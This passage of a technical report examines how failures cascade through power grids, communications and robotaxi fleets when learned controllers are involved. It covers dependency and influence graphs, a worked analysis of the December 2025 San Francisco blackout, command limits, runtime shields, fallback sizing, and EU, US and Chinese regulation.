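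Many failures with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. In the earlier example of three lines from a power station to a city, if a controller wrongly opens line 1, the city stays connected through the other two lines, so the connectivity loss is zero. But those two lines then overload and the city loses its supply. A planner who wants to know what one wrong command could do needs the right answer for that particular line, which good results on average don't guarantee.

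LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, also found that graph measures could estimate average damage reasonably well but were often far off in single scenarios. For example, the size of the largest connected group exaggerates the damage when a grid splits into two halves that can each supply their own customers. The researchers compared nine measures of damage with a full alternating-current calculation, which includes voltage, on a 24-node test grid. They disabled the nodes one by one in 1,000 random orders and did the same with the lines.

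Accuracy generally improved as the measures included more about the grid. One measure that added only generator capacity and customer demand, without the physics of flow, did much better than the purely topological ones. Even the linear power-flow equation nearly always underestimated the damage, partly because it leaves out voltage. Hines and colleagues used that equation, so their simulated blackouts may have been too small. LaRocca and colleagues measured only the immediate damage, so their test doesn't show how well any measure predicts a cascade.

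### Links that help as well as harm

In most dependency graphs, arrows represent only ways that harm can spread, so adding an arrow never lowers the total in the previous section's chain-risk formula. But engineers connect power grids to communication networks to help them control the grid, and a graph that omits this benefit will always make fewer connections look safer.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested how much the omission matters. They copied a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and randomly moved 10% of the copy's link ends to make a communication network. They then linked a varying share of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the communication network, disabled 5% of the nodes at random and followed the cascade. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each setting.

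Their purely topological model works like the coupled networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, where damage passes back and forth until both networks have broken into the same groups. The other three models calculate power flows and include a control centre. Once a minute, it collects measurements from the nodes it can reach and calculates which reductions in generation and demand would relieve the overloads at the lowest cost. The three models differ in how the networks affect each other when something fails.

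| Model | How failures pass between the networks | Effect of adding links |
|---|---|---|
| Purely topological | A break in either network breaks the other | Harmful |
| "Ideal smart grid" | Communication nodes have batteries and keep working | Helpful |
| "Non-ideal smart grid" | A communication node may fail if its area loses power | Helpful |
| "Vulnerable smart grid" | As above, and a failed communication node also shuts down the generators and customers at its partner | Harmful |

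In the non-ideal model, a communication node in an area that has lost half its demand has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, the control centre loses contact with it and possibly with other nodes beyond it. More links still helped, because the remaining control stopped enough overloads from spreading. Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable model extreme, since engineers normally design communication and power equipment so that one can survive the other's failure.

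The topological model favours removing every link largely because it leaves out the links' useful functions. The choice between the other models depends on engineering details that an arrow labelled "depends on communications" omits, such as whether a control cabinet has a battery and what a substation does when it stops receiving instructions.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models two networks that can exchange load through links between them. Each node can hold a limited load and passes all of it to its neighbours when it exceeds the limit. Increasing the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of its load. With more links than that, large cascades became more common again, because each network received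 more load from the other and the links added capacity that could feed larger cascades. The model fits two neighbouring power grids better than a grid and its control system, and it leaves out the physics of power flow, but its results confirm that the effect of a link depends on what passes through it.

### What a wrong command would do

The control centre in the simulations by Korkali and colleagues sometimes lacks information, but it always calculates the best action for the information it has. It never receives a false measurement or optimises for the wrong goal. Their finding that links help therefore applies to controllers that issue sound commands, and it may not hold for a learned controller.

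Suppose a fault disconnects line 1 in the three-line example. If the control centre cuts the transfer to 240 MW, the city keeps most of its supply. If it does nothing, the city is no worse off than it would have been without a control link. But when there is no fault, a wrong command to open line 1 would black out the city, which could not have happened without the link.

As a rough estimate of how rare such commands would have to be, suppose sound control prevents one blackout every two years, and the controller makes a decision every minute, or about a million in that time. If each of its worst errors causes a blackout of the same size, the link does more harm than good once these errors exceed about one in a million decisions. Protective devices would stop some bad commands, so the actual threshold would be higher. However, the controller's error rate would probably rise during a cascade.

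Some experiments have included harmful commands. In the simulations by Sami and colleagues described earlier, five of the six learned agents increased the average number of lines lost on the largest grid. Faraji and colleagues describe an experiment by Palleti and colleagues in which cyberattacks on connected physical test facilities for water treatment and water distribution had physical effects that spread from one facility to the other. A malicious command is like a controller's error because the equipment receives a valid instruction with a harmful effect. But an attacker can aim for the greatest damage, so attacks are closer to a worst case than to a typical mistake.

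Neither experiment varied how often a controller gives bad commands in a grid that also depends on a communication network. Researchers could do this in the model of Korkali and colleagues by replacing the optimiser with a learned policy, or by corrupting a chosen share of the optimiser's commands. They could then find the error rate at which adding links stops helping. The results would still understate some dangers, because the model's control centre can only reduce generation and demand, and a controller that can also open lines or change voltage settings could do harm in more ways.

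### Influence graphs

An influence graph has an advantage over ordinary network maps because its arrows can join lines that are far apart. In the blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States, failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, estimate the arrows from many simulated cascades.

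They first sort the outages in each cascade into rounds, starting a new round after a gap of at least 30 seconds. For each line i they then estimate λ_i, the average number of outages that follow its failure in the next round, and g_ij, the share of those outages that occur on line j. If two lines fail together and three more follow, each of the two receives credit for one and a half. The chance that a failure of line i leads to a failure of line j in the next round is

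h_ij = 1 − e^(−λ_i·g_ij)

If an outage on line i causes an average of two further outages, and a quarter of those occur on line j, the chance that line j fails as a result is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

In a small grid with nine lines, one line had a λ of 3.78 and each of the others had a λ below 1. When that line failed first, there were about five outages in total, including its own. But no other outage caused it to fail, so strengthening it against overloads would not have stopped cascades that began elsewhere. Strengthening two other lines would have been more effective against those cascades. An ordinary map of the grid doesn't show which lines start cascades and which pass them on.

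For a larger test, Hines, Dobson and Rezaei used a version of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. They simulated the loss of every possible pair, 4,191,960 in all, of which only 3,170 led to further outages. The influence graph they built from these results reproduced the distribution of cascade sizes well but generated too few of the very longest cascades, which planners most need to anticipate. The close match is also weak evidence of predictive power, because they tested the graph against the same simulated cascades they had used to build it.

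In a second, more demanding test, researchers used the graph to choose ten lines, doubled those lines' limits and reran the simulator. Cascades with 50 or more outages became 94% less likely. The following averages cover 614 starting failures that originally led to at least ten more outages.

| Grid | Further outages | Demand cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 5,910 MW |
| Ten lines chosen by a standard ranking | 42.5 | 3,682 MW |
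| Ten lines chosen with the influence graph | 14.1 | 1,324 MW |

Upgrades chosen using the influence graph were much better than those chosen using the standard method, at least for the simulated grid. The standard method ranks lines by how much trouble they cause when they fail first, whereas the influence graph identifies lines that matter once a cascade is under way.

Influence graphs also make assumptions that a learned controller could violate. They treat each outage in a round as acting alone, so they can miss two outages that are dangerous only in combination. They also assume that each round depends only on the one before it. If the simulator produced the cascades without the learned controller, the arrows don't reflect its errors. Installing the controller would change which outages follow which, so the utility would have to estimate the arrows again.

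*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions to build a controller. Its policy takes the status and loading of every line as input, so its decisions can depend on earlier outages as well as the latest ones. After each round, the policy can disconnect one line or do nothing. To discourage needless switching, the researchers started training from a policy that nearly always did nothing, and subtracted a little reward for each disconnection.

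Zhou and colleagues tested the controller on 1,000 simulated cascades on each of two grids. On the larger grid, which has 118 nodes, it clearly reduced the number of rounds and failed lines but only slightly reduced the demand cut off. They attribute this to the reward, which gives lost demand less weight than the other harms. By their formula, one more failed line lowers the reward by about one point, while cutting off half the remaining demand lowers it by only half a point, even though most customers would care more about the lost demand.

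The controller also needs time to act. Zhou and colleagues cite records in which rounds of outages were typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, but the fastest part of the 2003 blackout left far less time. They recommend a quick check, using rules or a power-flow calculation, before any high-stakes action.

### Recorded cascades between sectors

Dependency graphs usually cover several sectors, so tests on power grids alone aren't enough to judge how useful they are. The best-known evidence on real cascades between sectors comes from a database of news reports. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) analysed the European cases when the database held more than 2,375 serious incidents worldwide. A year later, the database held more than 4,500.

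van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, found that cascades were not rare but that most stopped quickly. They mainly followed a few one-way routes out of energy and telecommunications. According to Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010), in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, fewer sectors drove cascades than many dependency models suggest. The 2009 analysis found hardly any reports of cascades caused by two sectors depending on each other. A graph that includes every dependency its authors can imagine may therefore exaggerate how widely failures usually spread.

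A 2004 telecommunications failure in Rome, which Stergiopoulos and colleagues use as an example, fits this pattern. A broken pipe flooded a major telephone facility, cutting its main power and preventing the backup generators from starting. The failure disrupted check-in at Fiumicino airport, post offices, banks, a press agency and telephone services, and the local electricity distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. All of these depended directly on the facility, so even a graph with one central node and six arrows describes most of what happened. A learned controller at the electricity distributor would have lost its measurements when the human operators did.

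The pattern may be less reassuring than it looks, because news reports are more likely to cover a closed airport than a fault that travels back to where it started. Some studies also trace failures in only one direction. *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* starts with a major power outage and examines which other systems then fail. It covers the 2003 blackout, a 1998 ice storm in Quebec and three Florida hurricanes in 2004. The news database predates robotaxi fleets and most learned controllers, so it contains little evidence about any routes they may have added for failures to spread.

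van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That would follow if the harm were spread fairly evenly among cascades, but a few large ones may cause most of it. EE Power's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid* describes a study of 14,557 power disruptions in Italy and 478 blackouts elsewhere in Europe, in which cascading blackouts accounted for 91% of the power lost. Those cascades were inside power grids, which a graph of sectors may represent as a single node.

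Short chains of failures can also do great harm. In *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, Bahmani (2026) reviewed 43 disasters between 1980 and 2025 and found that severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which critical functions failed. Monitoring and control was a recurring weak point, as were transport, emergency coordination and essential services. All 43 events had already become cascades, so the review can't show how often a disruption stops early. Still, it suggests that a planner using a dependency graph should worry more about which functions a failure could reach than about how many steps it would take to reach them.

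### A graph of the San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 allows a rough test of what a dependency graph would have shown in advance. The analysis below is original to this report and uses the facts given earlier, not a model from Waymo or the city. Because hindsight makes it easier to draw the right graph, the aim is to identify which parts an ordinary analyst would probably have included.

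The main chain is easy to draw in a dependency graph. Traffic signals need electricity from the substation, traffic needs working signals, and ambulances and buses need moving traffic. Waymo's depot also depended on the substation, so a second arrow runs from the substation to the robotaxi fleet. With this graph, an analyst who knew where the depot was could have foreseen that one power cut might both make the streets harder to drive on and force the company to call its cars back.

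A dependency graph would probably have missed the queue for remote assistance. An analyst might have added a node for the remote staff and concluded that a power cut in San Francisco wouldn't disable it, since some of the staff worked abroad and their data links didn't depend on one local substation. The staff did keep working throughout, but too many cars needed them at once, which a node that can only work or fail can't represent.

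A single weight would also misrepresent how the wait depends on the size of the blackout. Take the invented figures used earlier for the fleet, with 800 cars, 70 agents and one minute per answer. Suppose each car asks a question every 20 minutes of driving on a normal day. In a blackout it also passes a signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at half of those that are dark. If s is the share of signals that are dark, the average driving time between questions is

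D = 1/(0.05 + 0.25·s)

and once a queue has formed, the wait settles at 800/70 − 1 − D minutes.

| Signals dark | Driving time between questions | Wait for an agent | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 min | None | 0 |
| 10% | 13.3 min | None | 0 |
| 20% | 10 min | 0.4 min | 30 |
| 30% | 8 min | 2.4 min | 170 |
| 40% | 6.7 min | 3.8 min | 263 |

No queue forms until about 18% of the signals are dark, so an analyst who estimated the weight from small outages would have set it to zero. The threshold also changes as the fleet grows. With 400 cars, no queue would form until about 65% of the signals were dark, so a weight that was right one year could be badly wrong after the company doubled its fleet.

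The graph might also have lacked an arrow from traffic back to the substation. Traffic can slow the crews dealing with the fault that disrupted it, as when firefighters had to move a Waymo car outside the substation. If each hour of outage added three minutes of delay from blocked roads, a six-hour outage would last about 6.3 hours. The actual effect was probably smaller, since the crew could move the car. But an analyst whose graph only shows power affecting traffic wouldn't think to check whether a larger fleet could make the delay serious.

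An analyst would probably also have missed the queue on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, because it is a logical dependency and assessments rarely include those.

### What simple graphs are good for

Despite these gaps, the city could have used the graph to identify a useful precaution. Korkali and colleagues suggest putting backup batteries on traffic signals along critical routes to weaken the link between the power grid and traffic. Because this interrupts the chain near its start, it also protects against later effects that the analyst has missed. Had San Francisco done this on enough streets, fewer cars would have sent confirmation requests while the batteries lasted, even if nobody had foreseen the queue.

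Graphs can also rank systems correctly even when they mispredict single failures. When Korkali and colleagues compared five kinds of uncoupled network, a simple contagion model and the power-flow model put them in nearly the same order of robustness. The square lattice was the most fragile, closely followed by the real grid's layout, and the network with a few highly connected hubs was the most robust. Such a ranking may be enough for a planner choosing between broad designs. However, the contagion model underestimated how vulnerable the real layout was.

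Graphs also need little information. A regulator can draw one from a list of who supplies whom, whereas a power-flow model needs the limits and reactances of thousands of lines, and companies keep some of that data secret for security reasons. If an analyst can't estimate how likely a failure is to spread, the method behind CIDA, the program described in the previous section, lets them set every likelihood to 1. The chain from the substation to the pharmacy then scores 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 instead of 2.8. This score isn't a forecast, but it shows how severe the damage could be in the worst case.

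Graph measures are also quick to compute. On the 24-node grid, LaRocca and colleagues needed about 0.1 seconds per scenario with the simplest measures and 3.5 to 10.8 seconds with the full power-flow calculation, and they expect the gap to widen sharply on larger grids. They also found that combining several graph measures gave better predictions than using one. An analyst could use these measures to screen very many failures, then simulate the most worrying in detail. But the screening could discard cases such as the wrongly opened line in the three-line example, where the graph measure shows no damage. Adding line limits to the screening would catch that case with little extra computation.

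### Repairing the graphs

One fix is to give learned controllers their own nodes in the graph. Each node would need at least three states, because a controller can work properly, stop sending commands or send wrong ones. Suppose a controller is silent 1% of the time and wrong 0.1% of the time. If silence causes an outage one time in 50 and wrong commands cause one half the time, wrong commands would cause two and a half times as many outages as silence. A graph that shows only whether the controller is running would leave out this larger risk from wrong commands.

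Copies of the same software should also share a node, with arrows to every site that runs it. Valdez and colleagues report that components' tendency to fail together helps predict how large a cascade in a power grid will become, which supports grouping copies this way. Finding out which sites run the same software is difficult, because a regulator would need a register of controllers and their versions, and suppliers might not want to provide one.

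State-dependent arrows, whose strength changes with conditions such as how many signals are dark or how heavily loaded the lines are, would address the problem of the remote-assistance queue. Schauer et al. (2018) take a step in this direction with CERBERUS, a model that treats dependencies as probabilistic and simulates how failures spread. Its nodes can lose part of their capacity without failing completely, which would suit a team of remote agents that is still answering but falling behind.

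An influence graph needs far more data if its arrows depend on loading. For the Polish grid, with 2,896 lines and transformers, the graph has about 8.4 million possible arrows, and estimating separate ones for light, normal and heavy loading would triple that number. Only 3,170 of the simulated initial disturbances led to further outages. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei had too few examples of most pairs, so they already had to assume that the pattern of arrows stays the same throughout a cascade. Records of dependencies between companies are much thinner, so a formula with a few measurable quantities makes more sense there. The queue calculation for San Francisco, for example, needs only the fleet size, the number of agents, the time per answer and how often cars request help.

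The most thorough fix is joint simulation, which runs the controller, the physical system and the systems around them together. Zhou and colleagues did part of this for power grids by extending the Grid2Op simulator so that failures spread from line to line and the run can continue after customers lose power, which the standard contests don't allow. A utility could simulate the same initial failures with and without a learned controller, then use the difference in lost demand to set the arrows in a wider dependency graph. The simulation would also need to include voltage.

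Joint simulation can also miss cascades, because it produces only the kinds of failure that its builders made possible. A simulation of San Francisco with dark signals and 800 robotaxis would still have missed the queue if the programmers had assumed that every question from the cars gets an immediate answer. To include the queue, they would first have had to ask how many people answer the questions and what the cars do while they wait.

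## Limits, fallbacks and rules that contain a failure

Even when a simulation correctly predicts how an error would spread, engineers still have to stop it. They can limit what a controller may command, simulate each command before it takes effect, watch for unfamiliar conditions, hand control to a simpler controller or a person, and finally split the network into separate parts. All of these safeguards rely on information that may be wrong in an emergency. Laws and guidance add requirements, but most contain little about how a failure would affect other people's systems.

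### Limits on single commands

The simplest safeguard is a fixed range for each command. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI in infrastructure needs "bounded autonomy", the freedom to act only within set limits.

A limit on a controller's commands can keep oscillations from growing without end, even if it doesn't stop them. In the one-variable plant from earlier sections, the deviation follows x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + b·u(t), and the controller responds with u = −0.6·x. At b = 4, when the plant responds four times as strongly as in training, the oscillations grow without end. Suppose commands are limited to at most U = 0.2 in either direction. After a small disturbance, the oscillations grow until the limit takes effect, then stay between about 0.32 and 0.43 on either side of the target.

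The same limit does harm when the plant is normal and the disturbance is large. The controller can bring back only deviations smaller than

b·U/(1.1 − 1)

which is 2 when b = 1. A deviation of 3 grows to 3.1 and then 3.21, although the unrestricted controller would have halved it at each step. To choose U well, an engineer therefore has to know how strongly the plant responds and how large a disturbance it may face. A limit based on a year of calm weather could leave the controller too weak for a storm.

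Limits on single commands also don't prevent harmful combinations of commands. If a controller may open only one circuit breaker every half hour, operators have time to restore the N-1 margin after each mistake. But forty copies of the controller, each within its own limit, can open forty breakers in the same minute. The whole fleet therefore needs a shared limit, and the copies need a way to keep to it.

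### Shields that simulate an action first

A runtime shield is a program that simulates each proposed action and replaces it if the result would break a limit. Malik tested one in April 2026 on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid, where the learned policy could disconnect a line or do nothing. According to the paper's appendix, the shield simulated one step ahead and replaced the action with doing nothing if any line's loading would exceed 0.98, but the main text describes a search for the safe action closest to the proposed one. In another version, a high-level policy chose a goal for the grid's layout, and a lower layer carried it out subject to the shield.

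The table shows averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps, each with a forced line outage.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain policy's survival time, but lines still reached a loading of 1.14, well above the limit the shield was meant to enforce. A shield can reject a bad action without having a good one to replace it, and if an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded.

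With the two-level policy, the shield intervened only once every four runs, so the policy probably accounts for most of that result. Malik doesn't report how the policy performed during outages when it had no shield, which would have settled the question.

Malik also reports no result for an agent that never acts. In the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, such an agent lasted nearly 1,700 steps on average on a 14-substation grid without an opponent. Malik's unshielded policy lasted 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions, and an agent taking random actions behind a shield lasted 102. The shield may therefore have helped mainly by stopping poor policies from acting. Malik's paper still contains a note about inserting missing figures, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on its numbers.

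All four variants survived every step on the unfamiliar 118-node grid. Peak loading was 0.87 with both the two-level policy and the shield, 0.88 with the plain policy alone, 0.91 with the shield alone and 0.98 with the two-level policy alone. The full system was hardly better than the plain policy it was meant to improve on. On another unfamiliar grid, the full system lasted 190 steps on average. These results show that the controllers can cope with a new grid in fairly easy conditions, but they do not show that the shield was responsible.

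A shield's checks are only as accurate as its model of the grid, and in these tests it used the simulator's own model. Suppose the three lines between a power station and a city have reactances of 1, 1 and 2 and limits of 160, 160 and 100 MW. Line 1 has failed, but the shield's model still includes it. The controller proposes raising the transfer from 200 to 260 MW. The model predicts flows of 104, 104 and 52 MW, so the shield approves the change. But line 2 actually has to carry 173 MW, so it disconnects. Line 3 then overloads and disconnects too, and the city loses its supply.

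The model can also leave out the relevant physics. A shield that calculates only line loadings cannot detect when an action would raise the voltage too far.

How far ahead a shield needs to simulate depends on how long operators would need to undo the action. Suppose a tank will overflow in six hours and the shield simulates four hours ahead. It approves the action at first, but it repeats the check as time passes and detects the overflow after two hours. That leaves four hours, which is enough if somebody can drain the tank in one hour, but not if the only remedy is restarting a unit, which takes eight. Malik's shield simulated a single step, and the paper lists longer forecasts as future work, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

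### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A detector of unfamiliar conditions needs a record of what is normal and a threshold for raising an alarm. Many detectors compare the latest readings with the training data. This comparison fails when the readings look ordinary and only the plant's response has changed, as in the example at b = 4.

A detector works better if it compares the response with a prediction. In training, each step halved the deviation x, so the predicted next deviation is 0.5·x. At b = 4 the actual deviation is −1.3·x, a gap of 1.8·x. At b = 2, with two of the four lines out, the gap is 0.6·x, which is a useful warning because control is still good at that point.

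The gap also has to be large enough to distinguish from sensor noise. If the alarm sounds when the gap exceeds three times the typical noise, the deviation must be at least 5 times the noise at b = 2, and 15 times with only one line out. On a calm night the deviations may be too small to trigger the alarm, so the detector gives no warning until a disturbance arrives and the controller is already responding badly to it. Engineers can avoid this by adding small test movements to the commands and measuring the response, though this slightly disturbs the plant.

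Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so a detector sensitive enough to catch every dangerous change will also hand over control on many days when the learned controller would have done well. Each handover has risks of its own.

### Handing over control

A fallback controller has to work in the conditions that made the first one fail, and it has to take over in time. Suppose the deviation at b = 4 starts at 1 and grows by 30% a step, and equipment disconnects when it reaches 10. The deviation passes 10 at the ninth step. If the detector needs four steps to detect the failure, the deviation has already reached 2.86, and five steps remain before equipment disconnects. That gives an operator five minutes to respond if each step lasts a minute, but only five seconds if each lasts a second.

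A simpler controller with a gentler response (k = 0.3) would cut the deviation from 2.86 to 0.29 in one step and to 0.03 in the next. Switching control off would only slow the growth to 10% a step, so the deviation would reach the limit after 14 steps instead of five.

People are more adaptable than a simple rule, but they need time to understand the situation they take over. They also need regular practice at running equipment by hand, including when the screen shows wrong readings. Who can call for the handover also matters. Anyone on shift can do so at Yokkaichi, but a robotaxi passenger may have no way to move the car out of traffic.

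### Sizing a fallback for the whole fleet

A fallback that works for one machine can fail when hundreds need it at once. Where the fallback is a person, the number of staff needed is roughly

N·f·s/T

where N is the number of machines, f the share that ask for help at about the same time, s the time a person spends on each, and T the time a machine can safely wait.

If 1,000 cars each send a question every 20 minutes, and an agent takes one minute to answer each question, about 50 agents are busy on an ordinary day. If 600 of the cars send a question at about the same time in a blackout, each needs an answer within two minutes, before waiting in a traffic lane causes serious trouble. That takes 1,000 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 300 agents, or 500 if every car sends a question.

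A company is unlikely to keep 500 people on duty for an event that happens once a year, so it makes more sense to change the other quantities. If the cars can park and wait safely for 20 minutes, the ordinary staff of 50 is enough, with 30 agents answering the 600 questions and 20 serving the 400 cars still driving normally. But parking places are also a shared resource, so the company would have to count them too.

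After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told the state regulator that its incident managers had over 100 years of combined experience in public safety, and that more than 100 specialists were available around the clock. Such a team can decide earlier to withdraw the fleet. These figures don't measure how many requests from cars Waymo can answer in a minute, which determined the length of the queue.

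Automatic fallbacks also need to be checked for what happens when many trigger at once. For example, 200 batteries might each feed 5 MW into a grid that can withstand a sudden loss of at most 600 MW, with controllers that stop the battery when conditions look unfamiliar. A test on one battery would show a harmless loss of 5 MW, but a storm that triggered all 200 fallbacks would remove 1,000 MW at once, 400 MW more than the grid can withstand.

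One remedy is for each battery to hold its last output for a random time of up to 20 minutes before it stops. The grid then loses about 50 MW a minute, which other power stations may be able to replace. Holding an old command is risky if conditions are changing quickly, so engineers would have to test the delay in simulation. A grid operator could also add "every copy of this software falls back at once" to the list of single failures that the grid must survive under the N-1 rule. That would reveal the problem before the batteries were connected, if the operator knew which software they ran.

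### Cutting the network apart

If an error gets past all these safeguards, grid operators can contain the failure by dividing the network into islands. Each island has to supply itself as soon as the lines open, so operators need to know where generation and demand nearly match. Most of New England managed to supply itself this way in August 2003.

A poor choice leaves very little time to correct it. The frequency of an island that is short of power initially falls at a rate of

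f₀·ΔP/(2·H·S)

hertz per second. Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortage and S is the total rating of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which their spinning parts store enough energy to supply that rating. With 1,000 MW of generators at full output, 1,200 MW of demand and an H of 4 seconds, a 60-hertz grid loses 1.5 hertz a second. It passes 59.3 hertz, where automatic load shedding starts, in about half a second. Without load shedding, it would reach 57.5 hertz, where generators start to disconnect, in 1.7 seconds.

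Operators therefore have to plan the line cuts and the load shedding together, and keep updating the plan, since an island with plenty of solar power at noon may have none at eight in the evening. Opening the lines too early also does damage, because they could have brought in power from neighbouring grids.

Engineers can also separate software by cutting a controller's data link or by updating a few sites at a time. Gradual updates limit how many copies can share a new fault. Cutting a data link can be risky because every controller that depends on it switches to its fallback at the same moment, which may be what happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan.

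### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

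Most learned controllers are used to optimise something, so their regulatory status will usually depend on what happens when they fail. That assessment depends largely on how many steps a regulator is willing to trace from the failure to the harm.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, mostly covers the immediate effects of a failure. It classes software that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals as high-risk. For a similar system that also communicates with road users, it lists gridlock and blocked ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction. Software that only analyses traffic flow, without triggering changes, is not classed as high-risk. By that reasoning, the kind of advice Google's Green Light gives city engineers would probably not be high-risk either.

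Another example is software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under a person's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead grid staff and traders, affect the grid's stability and so disrupt the electricity supply. It still puts the software outside the high-risk category on the grounds that it lacks a "direct link" to harm. This amounts to ignoring indirect effects, through which cascading failures do their damage.

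A tool that warns a control room of coming outages isn't high-risk either, because it is only one precaution among several and a false warning creates no outage. This reasoning covers false warnings but not failures to warn, like those in FirstEnergy's control room in 2003. The European Commission has a practical reason to draw the line somewhere, since almost any control-room software can contribute to an accident. It also says its examples are not exhaustive and may be updated.

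The AI Act's list of infrastructure does not include chemical plants, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not be high-risk on that ground. A controller built into a machine may come under product rules instead, but under the 2026 amendment the EU will write requirements matching the AI Act's into the separate law on machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls this a sectoral approach.

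The infrastructure rules don't apply until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the earlier general starting date as 2 August 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for how robust a grid controller must be.

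Once the Act's rules apply, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage foreseeable risks to health and safety. That could include risks in other people's systems, but the Act gives no method for tracing a failure through them. The Act also requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but exempts systems used in infrastructure.

### Rules in North America and China

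The main document on AI in industrial control in the United States and allied countries is a set of principles from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. It covers several of the dangers described above, but operators are not legally required to follow it.

Recent work on grid reliability and AI mostly concerns AI's demand for electricity. The proposals that NERC and PJM sent to federal regulators in November 2026 deal with large computing loads, such as the data centres in Virginia that disconnected from the grid at the same time. They address the harm that one company's automatic equipment can do to everyone else's supply, and many copies of a learned controller could do the same kind of harm. The N-1 rule also requires operators to study effects across the whole grid, whatever software they use. But it covers the loss of a component rather than a wrong command, and it doesn't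 extend to the water pumps and traffic signals that depend on the grid.

California comes closest to asking about effects on others. The state's Public Utilities Commission opened a review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025. After the December blackout, it asked companies how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, and how this had affected police, fire crews and other emergency services. Waymo replied that it could not speculate about the emergency services' experience. The city's records supplied much of the missing information, which suggests that regulators can't rely on operators alone to analyze wider effects.

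Waymo also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the review should address, because its cars had handled most dark signals and it had already identified improvements. It opposed a proposal to make companies file a new 30-day attestation whenever they changed where or under what conditions they operated in a way that affected passenger safety plans. A move onto motorways might trigger such a filing, but the queue in San Francisco resulted from the ratio of cars to agents. Requiring companies to report that ratio and test it against a city-wide blackout would address the failure more directly.

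California already collects counts of stopped robotaxis in quarterly reports. Waymo voluntarily released its figures for the blackout but maintained that such data are generally confidential. Without the regular figures, a city can't tell how close a fleet is to its limit. The review was still open on 30 June 2026, when a judge in another case discussed it (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The United States had no national law on the safety of driverless cars as of May 2026, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). A bill was in draft, and earlier versions had failed in 2017 and 2021.

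China acted faster and more bluntly, suspending new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide a few weeks after the cars stopped in Wuhan. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities. This kept fleets from growing further beyond what their fallbacks could handle, but did not address the cars already on the road. It also applied to every company, whether or not its cars shared the fault. The pause ended by late July without a published explanation from Baidu, so other companies may have learned little from it.

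### Whether to add heavier rules

Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments and companies apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure now, while heavy investment in the technology can pay for resilience. They cite their earlier work on cloud computing, where a few companies came to control systems that everyone relies on and several large outages followed. Learned controllers could become concentrated in the same way. It is also cheaper to design a parking manoeuvre or a staggered fallback into a fleet than to add one to thousands of machines already in service.

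Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic because they postpone the burden without removing much of it. Heavy rules can also keep old equipment in use when a learned controller would be safer. For example, speed limits set by a learned controller on Interstate 24 in Tennessee seem to have reduced crashes.

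The harm from delaying a controller is easy to underestimate because nobody investigates an accident as one the missing controller would have prevented. Suppose a controller would save 20,000 customer-hours of lost power a year, and a review delays it by 16 months. Customers lose about 27,000 hours of power that the controller would have saved. If the controller will run for ten years and its worst error could start a cascade that causes a million customer-hours of lost power, the review is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of that cascade by more than about 0.27 percentage points a year. A reduction that large is plausible for software that can switch lines across a whole region. For a controller that moves two valves on one column, no review could prevent enough harm to justify the delay, because the worst error might only do harm equivalent to a few thousand customer-hours of lost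 power.

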